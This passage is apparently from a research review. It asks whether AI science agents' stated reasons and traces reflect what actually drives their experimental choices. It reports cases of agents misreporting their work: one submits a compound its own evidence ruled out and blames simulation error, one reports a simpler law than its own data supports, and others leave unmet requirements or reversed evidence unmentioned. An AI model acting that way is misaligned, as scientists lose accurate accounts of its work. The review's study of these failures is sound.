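The random genes also complicate the comparison between the two models. At 11 hits per 1,000, some 450 random genes would have supplied about five of Sonnet 4.5's 21.8 hits. The other 17 or so came from about 550 genes the model chose, a hit rate of 3.1%. The same rough estimate for Sonnet 4.6, with about 70 random genes, also gives 3.1%. This comparison somewhat favours the older model, which chose fewer genes, because a model's earliest choices are usually its best. Still, much of the newer model's advantage may have come from sticking to the list of available genes. Wainrib and colleagues accept that they can't attribute the improvement to any single ability.

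The scaffold also instructed the model to look for genes with names similar to those of successful genes. It took up to four letters from the start of each successful gene's name, counted how often each set of letters occurred, and added the five most common to the prompt. Biologists often give related genes similar names, so a model that matched letters would make many of the same choices as one that reasoned about biology. TAF1 and TAF5, for example, belong to the same protein complex. If TAF1 is a hit and the model proposes the rest of the complex, its rationale may describe the complex without mentioning the letters.

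In one campaign, TAF1 was a hit in the first round and the agent tested 14 more TAF genes in the second, finding one more hit. The first hit probably prompted those choices, but the campaign doesn't show whether the agent linked the genes by their biology or by their shared name prefix. The shuffled condition doesn't show this either, because the scaffold computes its hint from the hits, so false hits presumably produced a false hint. To find out, the researchers would have to keep the true results and remove only the hint. They attribute the agent's advantage in this campaign to its use of name prefixes.

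Wainrib and colleagues also found that the agent with results used terms such as "complex", "family" and "subunit" 7.9 times per round, against 2.3 for the agent without results. They take this as a sign that the agent was exploiting the results. But its prompt had told it to test genes from the same complex as earlier successes, so some of the vocabulary may have come from the instructions, as with MASTER's keyword counts.

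Their most elaborate agent keeps a hypothesis register, a list in which the model records each hypothesis with its evidence, a confidence level and a status such as "active" or "abandoned". The scaffold puts the list into the next prompt, and the model rewrites it after seeing the new results. With Sonnet 4.6, this agent found 31.4 hits, 2.1 more than the simpler one. But this agent also received extra data on how each gene affected other features of the cell, so the register may not be the reason for the improvement.

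Readers can use the register to compare a stated belief with the next batch. In one campaign, the agent dropped its hypotheses about two gene families, CHD and HDAC, in the third round after repeated failures. It tested no more CHD genes, but it tested three more HDAC genes in the next round, all without success. It may have had another reason for choosing them. A more direct test would be to shuffle the entries in the register and see whether the batches change.

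### Removing the results instead

Shuffled results can mislead an agent as well as deprive it of information. In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) withheld results instead, to measure only what agents gain from true ones. Their benchmark contains 1,389 screens that used CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, to alter the activity of thousands of genes. They reserved most of these for training and tested language models on 20 more recent ones. Each model chose 100 genes in each of ten rounds. In one condition it saw which of the genes it had tested were hits, and in the other it saw only their names.

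The main score is an enrichment factor, which compares the hits found with the number expected from random choice:

$$\text{EF} = \frac{\text{hits found}}{\text{number of tests} \times \text{share of all genes that are hits}}$$

The number of tests includes invalid gene names and empty slots, so a model can't improve its score by leaving part of a batch blank. This number excludes real genes that the original screen never measured.

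| Model | With hit labels | Without hit labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 4.38 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.00 | 3.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.86 | 3.55 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.00 | 2.72 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.65 | 2.32 |

Removing the labels worsened the performance of all five models that Edwards and colleagues tested in this way. The agreement between models is slightly weaker evidence than it seems because they all worked on the same 20 screens, but it makes a general inability to use feedback unlikely.

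However, labels raised the scores by only 8–14%, whereas in Wainrib and colleagues' study, Sonnet 4.6 found 44% more hits with true results. The difference may come partly from the instructions. Edwards and colleagues added no hint about names and told the model to "use only your knowledge of biology", which could have discouraged it from using the results. Most of the models' success came from what they already knew, so if one of them had explained a choice by citing an earlier hit, it might well have made the same choice without that hit.

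The prompt asked for only a list of genes, so the models gave no explanations. They still made some use of experimental results without writing a reflection for the reader. Whether an agent writes a reflection is therefore not a reliable sign of whether it is learning from its experiments.

### Results, or just the list of past experiments?

An agent's past experiments can influence its next choice even if their results don't, by drawing its attention to certain candidates. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, call this context-stickiness. They ran five models on seven search problems, including choosing the conditions for a chemical reaction and the building blocks of a protein. The models tended to pick candidates that closely resembled those already in the prompt.

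Akke and colleagues suggest that this could explain Gupta and colleagues' result. Shuffling changes the outcomes but leaves the same candidates in the prompt, so an agent that stays close to them may search in much the same places. In Akke and colleagues' own experiments, the models did respond to new data, changing their estimates of which options were best by more than a rational statistician would.

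The same study compared what the models wrote about exploration with what they chose. The reasoning mentioned exploration in 92% of cases. Another language model rated how strongly each piece of reasoning expressed an intention to explore. The researchers measured how far the chosen candidates were from earlier ones, how rarely their components had appeared before, and how much new ground they covered. They corrected for exploration being easier early in a search.

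For models working without tools, the stated intention had no detectable correlation with distance or rarity and only a weak one with new ground covered. Akke and colleagues believe that the models intend to explore but are bad at finding unfamiliar candidates. If they are right, the rationale is an honest statement of the plan but a poor description of the batch. A scientist who read "this round explores new regions" would need to check the candidates to see whether it did.

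To test the influence of the experiment history, Akke and colleagues removed it from the prompt of an agent that had a statistical tool. The agent could still learn from past experiments through the tool, but it no longer saw the individual results. It then picked less familiar candidates, and its stated intentions matched its choices better. So the history had been leading the agent to choose more familiar candidates, and readers would not have learned this from a rationale about exploring.

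### Score, name or position?

An agent that responds to its history may still be responding to the wrong thing. It might favour an option because of its score, its name or its place in the list. *REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate these influences by changing one relationship at a time.

Their worked example has four actions with scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. If an agent must choose between just the first two, A and B, it will choose A whether it prefers high scores, prefers the name "A" or takes whichever action comes first. The table shows how the choices of these three kinds of agent differ when the history changes.

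| Change | Prefers high scores | Prefers the name "A" | Takes the first record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | A | A |
| Swap the scores of A and B | B | A | A |
| Reverse the order, keeping each score with its action | A | A | B |
| Swap the names in both the history and the menu | A, now called "B" | B, now called "A" | A, now called "B" |

Each change affects only one kind of agent. In a fourth change, Xu and colleagues move the names but leave the scores where they are. This alters both an action's score and its position, so it tests the two together.

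To allow for variation between runs, Xu and colleagues called the model twice with each history. For two histories $c$ and $e$, they calculated

$$T = B - \frac{W_c + W_e}{2}$$

Pairing each of the two calls with history $c$ with each of the two calls with history $e$ gives four pairs, and $B$ is the share of these pairs in which the choices differ. $W_c$ is 1 if the two calls with history $c$ gave different choices and 0 if they matched, and $W_e$ is defined the same way for history $e$. If the change to the history has no effect, $T$ averages zero.

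Xu and colleagues used this method on GPT-6 Astra, which had to choose among four ways of selecting training data for a classifier after reading 24 earlier choices and their scores. Swapping scores between actions gave a $T$ of 0.807. Moving actions together with their scores gave zero, as did renaming the actions throughout. In every case the model chose the action with the highest average score. The researchers had designed the histories so that simple rules would disagree. Choosing the action in the latest record, for instance, would have matched the model only 20% of the time.

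This is much clearer evidence of using results than a change in the number of hits. But the task had only four options, and their names gave the model little reason to prefer one. A model choosing among thousands of genes has far more prior knowledge to draw on. Names did have some influence in the four-option task when Xu and colleagues hid the scores. Renaming the actions then gave a $T$ of 0.125 with readable names and about zero with meaningless codes.

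In a longer test, GPT-6 Astra received eight earlier results, ran three new experiments and submitted one of 96 designs for a machine-learning pipeline. Swapping the earlier scores changed most of its first experiments and even more of its final submissions. The average quality of the submitted designs fell from 0.618 to 0.359, even though the three new experiments returned true results. A program that tried three designs at random and submitted the best it had seen scored 0.610 with the true history and 0.443 with the swapped one. The earlier results therefore strongly influenced the agent, but it did barely better than the random program when they were true and worse when they were false.

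The agent recovered better when fixing bugs in code. Swapping the recorded outcomes of earlier fixes changed its first choice in about 60% of cases but its final submission in only 17%. A rationale for its first attempt might accurately cite those outcomes even though the final submission depended more on what happened after that attempt.

Other models and scaffolds respond to different parts of the history. For the small model Qwen3-8B, moving intact records changed 15% of choices and swapping scores changed 25%. Xu and colleagues also tested a scaffold that kept only the 16 most recently received records. When the same records arrived in a different order, the scaffold discarded different ones, and GPT-6 Astra's choices often changed. The model could have given a faithful account of the records it saw without having any information that others existed.

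### From using a result to giving it as the reason

Whether results drive the next experiment therefore depends on the model and the scaffold, so a laboratory would have to test its own combination. Even if results did drive the choice, the written reflection might not have influenced it.

Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, tried to separate the two. They simulated searches for better protein variants using 36 existing datasets. A language model adjusted the settings of a prediction program and chose how to select the next 96 variants for measurement. In one condition, the language model revised its advice after each of six rounds. In the other, it advised only once, and the program kept learning from new measurements under the same settings.

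Zeng and Luo detected no advantage from the repeated revisions, either in ranking the variants or in finding the best ones. Replacing the detailed diagnostic report with a single score also made almost no difference to the ranking. They don't claim the conditions were equivalent, since they could have missed a small benefit. A log from the condition with repeated revisions would contain six rounds of reasoning about new evidence, but the search might have gone about as well with one round.

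Testing a particular reason requires a smaller change than shuffling a whole batch. Edwards and colleagues did this with AssayFormer, a neural network they trained on past screens to rank genes. It produces no written reasons. They removed one result at a time from its history and recorded how the ranking changed. In one screen, the results for the genes KCTD10 and NHLRC2 contributed strongly to the high ranks of CYFIP1, YARS2 and STRAP. The researchers note that these links describe how the network ranked the genes and needn't reflect any biological interaction.

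The same method would work on an agent that explains itself. Wainrib and colleagues give the example of an agent reasoning that ATP6V1A was a hit, so other parts of the V-ATPase protein complex may be hits too. A tester could relabel that gene as a miss, run the round several times with each label, and count the V-ATPase genes the agent picks. If it picked fewer when ATP6V1A was labelled a miss, the result cited in the rationale would have influenced the choice. With Wainrib and colleagues' scaffold, the tester would also have to keep the name hint unchanged. Otherwise, relabelling ATP6V1A would remove its letters from the hint's count, and that alone might make the agent drop the other genes.

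## Do the traces show evidence being weighed and beliefs revised?

Relabelling a gene can show whether one result affected one choice, but it takes many repeated runs. Ríos-García and colleagues instead read the traces for signs of good scientific practice. They concluded that the agents mostly don't test their hypotheses, use the results, or revise their beliefs when the results contradict them.

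### From a trace to a graph

In some of the study's eight scientific domains, the tasks followed a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation, while in others the agent had to discover something hidden, such as the ions in a solution or the layout of a circuit. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers analysed the reasoning in about 620 of the more than 25,000 runs. The analysed runs all used ReAct, a scaffold that asks the agent to write out its thoughts between tool calls.

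Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each trace and then linked them, for example a test to its result, or a result to a hypothesis it contradicts. The table shows labels from one run, in which an agent tried to identify an unknown compound.

| Label | Meaning | In this run |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A claim the agent could revise | The compound is a particular isopropyl ester |
| Test | An action that seeks information | Simulate the ester's spectrum |
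| Evidence | What the tool returns | A signal from six hydrogen atoms |
| Judgment | An interpretation of the evidence | The real spectrum has three there, so "this isn't isopropyl ester" |
| Update | A link from a hypothesis to its revision | None |
| Commitment | Settling on an answer the evidence doesn't fully support | Submit the isopropyl ester |

The spectrum shows how many hydrogen atoms produce each signal. An isopropyl group should give a signal from six hydrogens, but the real compound gave one from three. The agent noticed this and rejected its own hypothesis. But in its final answer it wrote that simulations can have errors, and submitted the ester anyway. The graph contains a contradiction but no update, a pattern that Ríos-García and colleagues call contradiction without repair.

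In another run, an agent requested a list of structures that matched a chemical formula. The list had 20 entries, including the correct one, but the agent kept guessing structures without consulting it.

### How often did the agents ignore evidence?

Ríos-García and colleagues searched the graphs for such patterns:

| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never revises a hypothesis | 71% |
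| The agent collects evidence and doesn't use it | 68% |
| The agent states a hypothesis and doesn't test it | 53% |
| Contrary evidence leads to a revised hypothesis | 26% |
| Several independent tests bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

These figures sound worse than they are. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains that 68% is the share of runs in which an agent ignored evidence at least once. The labelling instructions also treat every tool output as evidence, so an agent can be counted as ignoring evidence if it never mentions a list of files again. This may be why the rate was higher on routine workflows (82%) than on tasks with something hidden to discover (60%). Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most successful model, ignored evidence in 81% of its traces, against 35% for GPT-OSS-120B, but an agent that runs more tests also has more results to leave unused.

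The 71% of traces without a revision include runs in which the agent's first hypothesis was right, so it had no reason to revise it. If 29% of traces contain a revision and 26% contain one prompted by contrary evidence, then most of the agents that revised a hypothesis had a good reason to.

A more serious problem is that several of these patterns are identified by the absence of links between steps. A result counts as unused when no link connects it to a later step, but the labelling model was instructed to omit any link it was unsure about. The model also read each trace in windows of 20 messages that overlapped by five, so it could have missed links between distant steps. Three experts checked 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of the model's annotations, which supports the labels and links it recorded but is much weaker evidence that it left few links out.

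The results for individual models also call for some caution, because Ríos-García and colleagues give Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of revision after contrary evidence as 41% in a table but 4% in the accompanying text.

Even a perfect graph would cover only what the agent wrote. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent went from hypotheses to tests to results, then to more hypotheses or tests, but never stated a belief and then updated it. Its next test may still have depended on the last result. The models that Edwards and colleagues tested wrote no explanations, so a graph of their output would have shown no use of evidence, yet they found more genes when they could see earlier hits.

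### What the 41.4% measures

Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the poor reasoning to the models rather than the scaffolds. They cite their finding that reasoning ability accounts for 41.4% of the variance in task success and the scaffold for 1.5%, but these figures don't describe the traces.

To get these figures, they first gave each model separate sets of knowledge and reasoning questions for every domain. From the answers, they estimated the model's knowledge $\theta_K$ and reasoning ability $\theta_R$ in that domain. They then predicted the probability $p$ that an agent would succeed at a task. In simplified form:

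$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \lambda\theta_K + \psi\theta_R + \alpha_{\text{domain}} + \tau_{\text{task}} + \gamma_{\text{scaffold}} + \xi_{\text{tools}}$$

The last four terms stand for the domain and its difficulty level, the particular task, the scaffold, and the amount of detail in the tool descriptions. The percentages show how much each term contributes to the variation in predicted success. So the 41.4% means agents did better when their models had scored well on the reasoning questions. It doesn't mean that their traces contained better reasoning or that reasoning caused 41.4% of their successes.

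The shares also depend on which models the researchers compared. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60% on the easiest ion-identification tasks using ReAct, while GPT-4o scored 6%. If the three models had been equally able, the model's share would have been much smaller.

The graphs cover only ReAct, so they can't show whether the other scaffold produced the same patterns. Two experts also annotated 773 traces from both scaffolds by hand, and most of the behaviours they recorded varied more between models than between scaffolds. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 240 planning statements with ReAct and only 34 with the other scaffold, while its success rates with the two were often close. The scaffold can apparently change how much planning appears in a trace without changing the outcome much.

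### Continuing from someone else's reasoning

Ríos-García and colleagues also claim that the poor habits persist when an agent starts from a nearly complete successful attempt. Their experiment with inserted steps does not establish this, because it measured success rates rather than habits.

The failed attempts are more informative. Agents whose history contained all but the last one or two steps of a failed attempt identified the compound or ions at most 12% of the time. With the same kind of history on a routine machine-learning task, agents still succeeded at least 40% of the time. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that bad reasoning anchors the agent, which fits the ester run. But the scaffold also repeated every tool call from the failed attempt, and the ion task provides a limited volume of solution, so some agents may have had too little solution left for the test they needed.

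### What a structured trace records

Auditing many traces is easier when they share a format. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (Bansal and Balaji, 2026) provides 558 traces from seven models in a single format, covering tasks in drug discovery, materials science, genomics and scientific literature. Each step has separate fields for its number, the time, the phase of research, the agent's thought, its action, the observation that followed, any error, the reason for any change of strategy, and the agent's stated confidence.

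The three strongest models had similar success rates, from 84% to 89% as judged by other language models, but their traces were quite different. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.5 steps with errors per run, while GPT-5.4 averaged 0.08. Most of Claude's errors involved tools, such as looking up a gene in a database of chemicals. A developer could use the record of these errors to improve the agent, and could not have got it from the final answers.

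The figures for reasoning errors are much less useful. Bansal and Balaji report that 83.6% of GPT-5.4's errors were in its reasoning and recommend improving it, but that is 51 reasoning errors, compared with 153 for Claude. They also found these errors by searching for phrases such as "mistake" and "let me correct", so a model that corrects a mistake gets a worse score than one that leaves it uncorrected.

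The format also doesn't guarantee that an "observation" was actually observed. In the main runs, the simulated web search drew on the model's own knowledge, so a reader could mistake a remembered fact for a retrieved one. Bansal and Balaji added 60 runs with real database searches to address this.

Many runs were too short to show much about whether beliefs were revised. Half of the runs by the three strongest models had two steps or fewer, and some tasks were simple lookups, such as finding the band gap of gallium arsenide. Bansal and Balaji tried to predict success from features such as the number of errors and revisions, but none of their methods did better than always guessing the more common outcome.

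### Do newer models follow the evidence?

Ríos-García and colleagues tested models that are now old, and newer models may behave differently. In Wainrib and colleagues' gene searches, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained little from true results, while Sonnet 4.6 gained a lot.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents running more recent models 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. They also changed the data, removing the evidence for the correct answer in one version and reversing it in another so that it supported a different option. They call a correct answer evidence-grounded if the agent both changes its answer or reports the problem when the evidence is removed, and switches to the newly supported option when the evidence is reversed.

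| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

Haiku 4.5, the least accurate model, followed the evidence most often. Prior knowledge seems to be the main reason the others followed it less. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in the ten questions about genes with meaningless codes, the share of the Claude agents' runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. These agents could analyse the data, but they often stuck to what they already knew.

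Keeping a familiar answer can be reasonable. One agent had to name the gene that identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, after the researchers had deleted that gene from the data. It noted that PECAM1 was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left", and the question gave it no way to decline. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, agents gave the original answer less than half as often after the evidence was removed. Keeping the original answer is harder to justify when the data were reversed, because most of the agents that did so never mentioned a conflict.

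Zhang and Li also prove that nobody can establish from a single trace that an answer is grounded in the evidence. Two agents could write identical traces and answers on the original data, yet only one might change its answer when the data change. Any judge who sees only the original run must give both agents the same score.

### Why does the evidence go unused?

A graph may show that an agent didn't use a result, but not why. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) built artificial gene networks to find out. Each network had 20 invented genes and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The agent could run up to 31 experiments, then had to name the fault before proposing a treatment. Because the researchers knew the whole network, they could calculate which experiments would distinguish the true fault from other possible faults.

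Claude Opus 4.6 successfully treated all 20 medium-difficulty networks but identified the fault in only 55%, which is possible because a treatment can work by compensating for a fault elsewhere. Across seven models, agents ran at least one experiment that could distinguish the true fault from a rival in 91% of the relevant sessions, but named the true fault in only 30% of those sessions. One agent tested the gene it suspected in three ways, and each result favoured the true fault. After another 14 experiments, it still concluded that the gene it suspected was the fault.

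To locate the problem, the researchers gave the models evidence from earlier sessions with varying amounts of help:

| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible faults, and the result each predicts | 97–100% |
| The full record, two possible faults, and the results each predicts | 88–100% |
| The full record and two possible faults | 51–74% |
| The full record only | 37–77% |

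When the models were told what each fault would cause, they could find the decisive result in a full record and interpret it correctly. Their accuracy dropped when they had to predict the effects themselves. So an agent that appears to ignore evidence may have read it but been unable to work out which hypothesis it supports. The remedy would then be to give the agent a better model of the system rather than a reminder to consider all the evidence.

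The drop may be partly due to the test. The models had to answer within 1,024 tokens (a few hundred words), which left little room for calculating how a network of 20 genes would behave. The task was also hard. A program that knew the general formula for the networks' behaviour and tested every gene in both directions identified only 10% of the faults.

### Poor reasoning and misreported reasons

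The ester run shows that a trace can reveal poor reasoning even if its account of what caused the decision is wrong. The agent wrote down a contradiction and never resolved it, so a chemist can reject the answer whatever led the agent to submit it.

The agent blamed errors in the simulation, but the six hydrogen atoms follow from the structure it had proposed, so an imprecise simulation wouldn't explain them. The agent may have believed its excuse, or it may have submitted the ester because it had no better idea. A tester could rerun the agent from just before its final answer, adding a note that the simulator always counts hydrogen atoms correctly. If the agent still submitted the ester as often but gave a new excuse, the original excuse probably didn't drive the decision.

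Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, describes a similar case. An agent had to work out how drag depends on speed in an invented world where the true exponent was 1.6. Its own analysis gave about 1.54, but it reported the familiar law with an exponent of 1, citing simplicity. A physicist would want to know that the agent set aside its best estimate, and can learn this from the trace, but not whether the agent really valued simplicity or just favoured a law it had often seen in training. Agents in the same small study did abandon Newton's law of gravity in four out of five worlds where it was false.

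A single trace can also contain both good and bad reasoning. In *Position*, Eulig (2026) gave five agents a partly misleading hint about how to identify particles in a physics simulation. All five rejected the false part based on the evidence, but one then defended its chosen measurement with physics that its own data contradicted.

Traces like these are most useful for finding mistakes that agents recorded. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined the traces behind 64 submissions from nine research agents and found that some agents noticed they hadn't met a requirement but noted the shortfall instead of fixing it. A reader can act on such an admission without knowing why the agent stopped. A trace with no admission is much weaker evidence that the work is sound, since most of Zhang and Li's agents that kept their answers despite reversed data never mentioned the conflict.

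## Do the stated reasons predict experimental outcomes?

An agent's stated reason for an experiment usually implies a prediction about the result. If it proposes a copper catalyst because copper resists carbon deposits, copper should stay active longer than the other metals. A laboratory can check this without knowing why the agent really chose copper.

The result doesn't show whether the stated reason is faithful, because a false reason can influence a choice and a true one can have no effect on it, as in the invented cases of nickel and gold.

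### What does an explanation add to a forecast?

A correct forecast doesn't show that the explanation was any use, because a forecaster might have reached the same answer from a plain description of the experiment. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, tested this by asking a language model to forecast the same result under three conditions. In the first, it read only a description of the planned experiment and the data available beforehand. In the second, it also read the explanation that a research agent had written for that experiment. In the third, it read an explanation borrowed from another case instead. (Other researchers ask whether explanations help an observer predict the model's own behaviour, which has more to do with faithfulness.)

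If $R_D$, $R_M$ and $R_S$ are the average errors with the description alone, the matched explanation and the borrowed one, the gain over the description is

$$G_{\text{description}} = R_D - R_M$$

and the gain over the borrowed explanation is

$$G_{\text{alignment}} = R_S - R_M$$

A positive $G_{\text{description}}$ means that the agent's explanation improved on the description. A positive $G_{\text{alignment}}$ means that it also did better than an explanation written for something else, so the benefit didn't come merely from having more text.

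Ning and colleagues' experiments were changes to machine-learning programs. One program predicted whether a chemical would activate a particular receptor in cells. It described each molecule by the fragments around its atoms, and the planned change was to include larger fragments. In the agent's explanation, different fragments would more often share a slot in the program's list, which would lower its AUC by 0.010. In the borrowed explanation, written for a run with a different random seed, larger fragments would capture more of a molecule's ring structure and raise the AUC by 0.012. The AUC fell by 0.02018.

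| What the forecaster read | Forecast change in AUC | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | −0.003 | 0.01718 |
| Description and matched explanation | −0.013 | 0.00718 |
| Description and borrowed explanation | +0.001 | 0.02118 |

For this case, $G_{\text{description}}$ is 0.01718 − 0.00718 = 0.010, and $G_{\text{alignment}}$ is 0.02118 − 0.00718 = 0.014, so the agent's explanation received credit on both measures. Both explanations sound reasonable, and an expert might have accepted either, but they predict opposite effects from the same change.

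### Better agreement without better accuracy

Ning and colleagues repeated the comparison on 336 planned experiments and collected the forecasts before looking at the results. Of these, 120 used artificial learning problems, 72 used 12 toxicity tests from a public collection called Tox21, and 144 used 24 datasets from OpenML, a public library of machine-learning tasks. The forecaster made two separate forecasts under each condition, so the researchers could measure how much it disagreed with itself as well as how wrong it was. The Tox21 results were:

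| What the forecaster read | Average error | Average gap between the two forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.02056 | 0.01004 |
| Description and matched explanation | 0.02041 | 0.00357 |
| Description and borrowed explanation | 0.02023 | 0.00411 |

Matched explanations cut the disagreement by 64.5% and borrowed ones cut it by 59.1%, but neither changed the forecast error much. Over all 72 cases, $G_{\text{description}}$ was 0.00015 and $G_{\text{alignment}}$ was −0.00018. Given the uncertainty, the matched explanations could have improved or worsened the forecasts by up to about 15%, so Ning and colleagues describe a benefit as unconfirmed rather than ruled out.

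The forecasts probably converged because each explanation included predicted numbers. Two forecasters who read "−0.010" will both tend to answer near −0.010, whether or not it is right. In a follow-up with a related model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the numbers alone reduced disagreement more than the description of the mechanism alone, although the differences were small. When Ning and colleagues gave Flash the complete explanations in another run, its error rose from 0.01823 to 0.02020 with matched explanations and to 0.02013 with borrowed ones. Agreement between repeated forecasts was therefore not a sign of reliability in these tests.

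Matched explanations did not clearly improve forecasts over the description alone in the other two settings either. On OpenML, software had to extract the content of each explanation before the forecaster saw it, and in 78 of 144 cases it extracted nothing. Ning and colleagues later gave Flash the full text, and the average error was 0.0826 with the description alone, 0.0831 with the matched explanation and 0.0820 with the borrowed one. On the artificial problems, matched explanations beat borrowed ones on one of the two outcomes, with an error of 0.191 against 0.241. The error with the description alone was 0.227, and its difference from the matched figure could be chance. The borrowed explanations here concerned a different change to the program, so part of the matched explanations' advantage over them may have come from the borrowed text misleading the forecaster.

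### Could the forecaster have used a good explanation?

A forecaster that ignored explanations would also have produced gains near zero. To check for this, Ning and colleagues wrote some explanations themselves and created 40 classification tasks in pairs, one with a straight-line pattern in the data and one with a curve. The planned change was to give the program squared versions of its inputs, which should help only with curves. This change raised accuracy by an average of 11.4 percentage points on the curved tasks and lowered it by 1.1 points on the straight-line tasks.

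The researchers' note revealed which pattern a task had, but the description didn't. With the description alone, the forecasts had an average error of 6.391 percentage points. A true note reduced this to 3.795, while a false note, taken from the other task in the pair, increased it to 8.151. The error with the true note was therefore about 2.6 points lower than with the description alone ($G_{\text{description}}$) and about 4.4 points lower than with the false note ($G_{\text{alignment}}$). The forecaster evidently could use an explanation that contained the right information. Its two forecasts differed from each other more with the true note than without it (1.275 points against 0.768), even though they were more accurate.

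This makes the results for the agents' own explanations more informative, but the true note was an unusually strong clue, because knowing that the pattern is curved is nearly enough to work out the result. The control doesn't show that the forecaster would have noticed a subtler insight, such as one about a toxicity test.

A good explanation might also have earned no credit, for two reasons. First, on Tox21, the borrowed explanation came from a run that had the same toxicity test, amount of data and planned change, and differed only in its random seed. In 27 of 36 pairs, the change moved the AUC in the same direction. A sound explanation for one run would therefore often have been sound for the other, which would keep $G_{\text{alignment}}$ small. Second, DeepSeek V4 Pro both wrote the explanations and made the original forecasts, so it might have worked out the same mechanism from the description,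 which would keep $G_{\text{description}}$ small. A chemist who didn't already know the mechanism could have learned more from reading the explanation.

### Plausible mechanisms in cell biology

In *Plausibility Is Not Prediction*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could predict if a given drug would change the activity of a given gene. They used measurements from melanoma cells treated with hundreds of drugs. The models received descriptions of the drug, the gene and the cells, along with some earlier results, and had to reason through the biology before answering yes or no. The test covered 74,642 drug-gene pairs, and the drug changed the gene's activity in 29.0% of them.

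For comparison, the researchers used a rule that ignored the drug and scored each gene by how often other drugs had changed it. They calculated the AUC across all combinations and also for each gene separately. The per-gene AUC is a harder test because a model has to distinguish which drugs affect the gene, and giving higher scores to genes that respond to almost every drug doesn't help.

| Method | Answered yes | AUC, all combinations | AUC within a gene |
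|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 92.1% | 0.365 | 0.389 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.8% | 0.742 | 0.465 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.3% | 0.666 | 0.492 |
| Gene's usual response | – | 0.990 | 0.500 |

Mistral 7B answered yes to nearly every question. The tendency to answer yes too often mostly affected the smaller and older models, and GPT-5.4 mini did so too rarely, although Yuan and colleagues present the tendency as a general failing of such prompts. The poor within-gene scores are a more general problem, though they are slightly too low because the researchers penalised unanswered questions. Without that penalty, the three models would probably have scored between 0.52 and 0.55, still close to guessing. Their explanations connected particular drugs to particular genes, but the models were barely able to predict which drugs would affect a given gene.

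One question was whether gemfibrozil, a drug that lowers blood fats, would change GADD45B, a gene involved in the response to stress. The prompt included instructions to build a chain of causes from the drug to the gene and to "focus primarily on constructing the positive mechanism". It also included results for other drugs, and six of the first eight had not changed GADD45B. Qwen3.5-9B answered yes, but gemfibrozil didn't change the gene. A model with a lot of biological knowledge can build a chain between almost any drug and almost any gene, so the chain is little evidence that the drug will change the gene.

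Yuan and colleagues then developed CORE, a method that finds related drugs and separates those that changed the gene from those that did not. With this evidence, Qwen3.5-9B put the probability for gemfibrozil at 0.095. That number may not have come from the model's reasoning, because the prompt included 0.095 as a default. The default was the average of two scores that CORE's formula gave the gene, 0.102 from related drugs and 0.088 from genes with similar responses.

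Across all combinations, CORE raised GPT-5.4 mini's AUC to 0.980, but its prompt also included the gene's usual response, which scores 0.990 without any model. Within genes, GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.556 and CORE's formula alone scored 0.574. In a second dataset, where researchers silenced genes in leukaemia cells, the formula scored 0.711 and the best language model 0.607. Comparing related experiments improved prediction, but asking a language model to reason about the comparison added little accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

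Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, found a similar gap in forecasts of scientific advances. Given four possible ways to solve a problem, GPT-5.4 identified the one that later worked 79.2% of the time. When asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49.1% of the time, which is about chance. Apart from the need for a forecast, the tasks also differ because the first guarantees that one of the four approaches will succeed. Still, a laboratory deciding what to fund usually faces the second kind of question.

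### Predictions fixed in advance

An explanation should count as predictive if it leads to a specific prediction before anyone knows the result, and if that prediction is more accurate than one made from the description alone. "Copper will resist carbon deposits" is too vague for this test, but "Copper will keep at least half its activity for 50 hours" could turn out to be false, and a forecaster who hasn't read the explanation can try to predict the same outcome.

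A prediction that a change will help is seldom specific enough to test the reasoning behind it. On the artificial problems, Ning and colleagues' agents predicted the direction of change for 111 of their proposals, and 109 of those predictions were for an improvement. They were right 65 times, one more than if they had always predicted an improvement.

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had agents make firmer commitments. Six recent models read new papers on language technology and proposed 415 small experiments. For each one, the agent named a result and a threshold, then gave the probability that the result would pass it. Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average of

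$$(p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the result passed and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% for a result that passes therefore scores 0.09, and lower scores are better.

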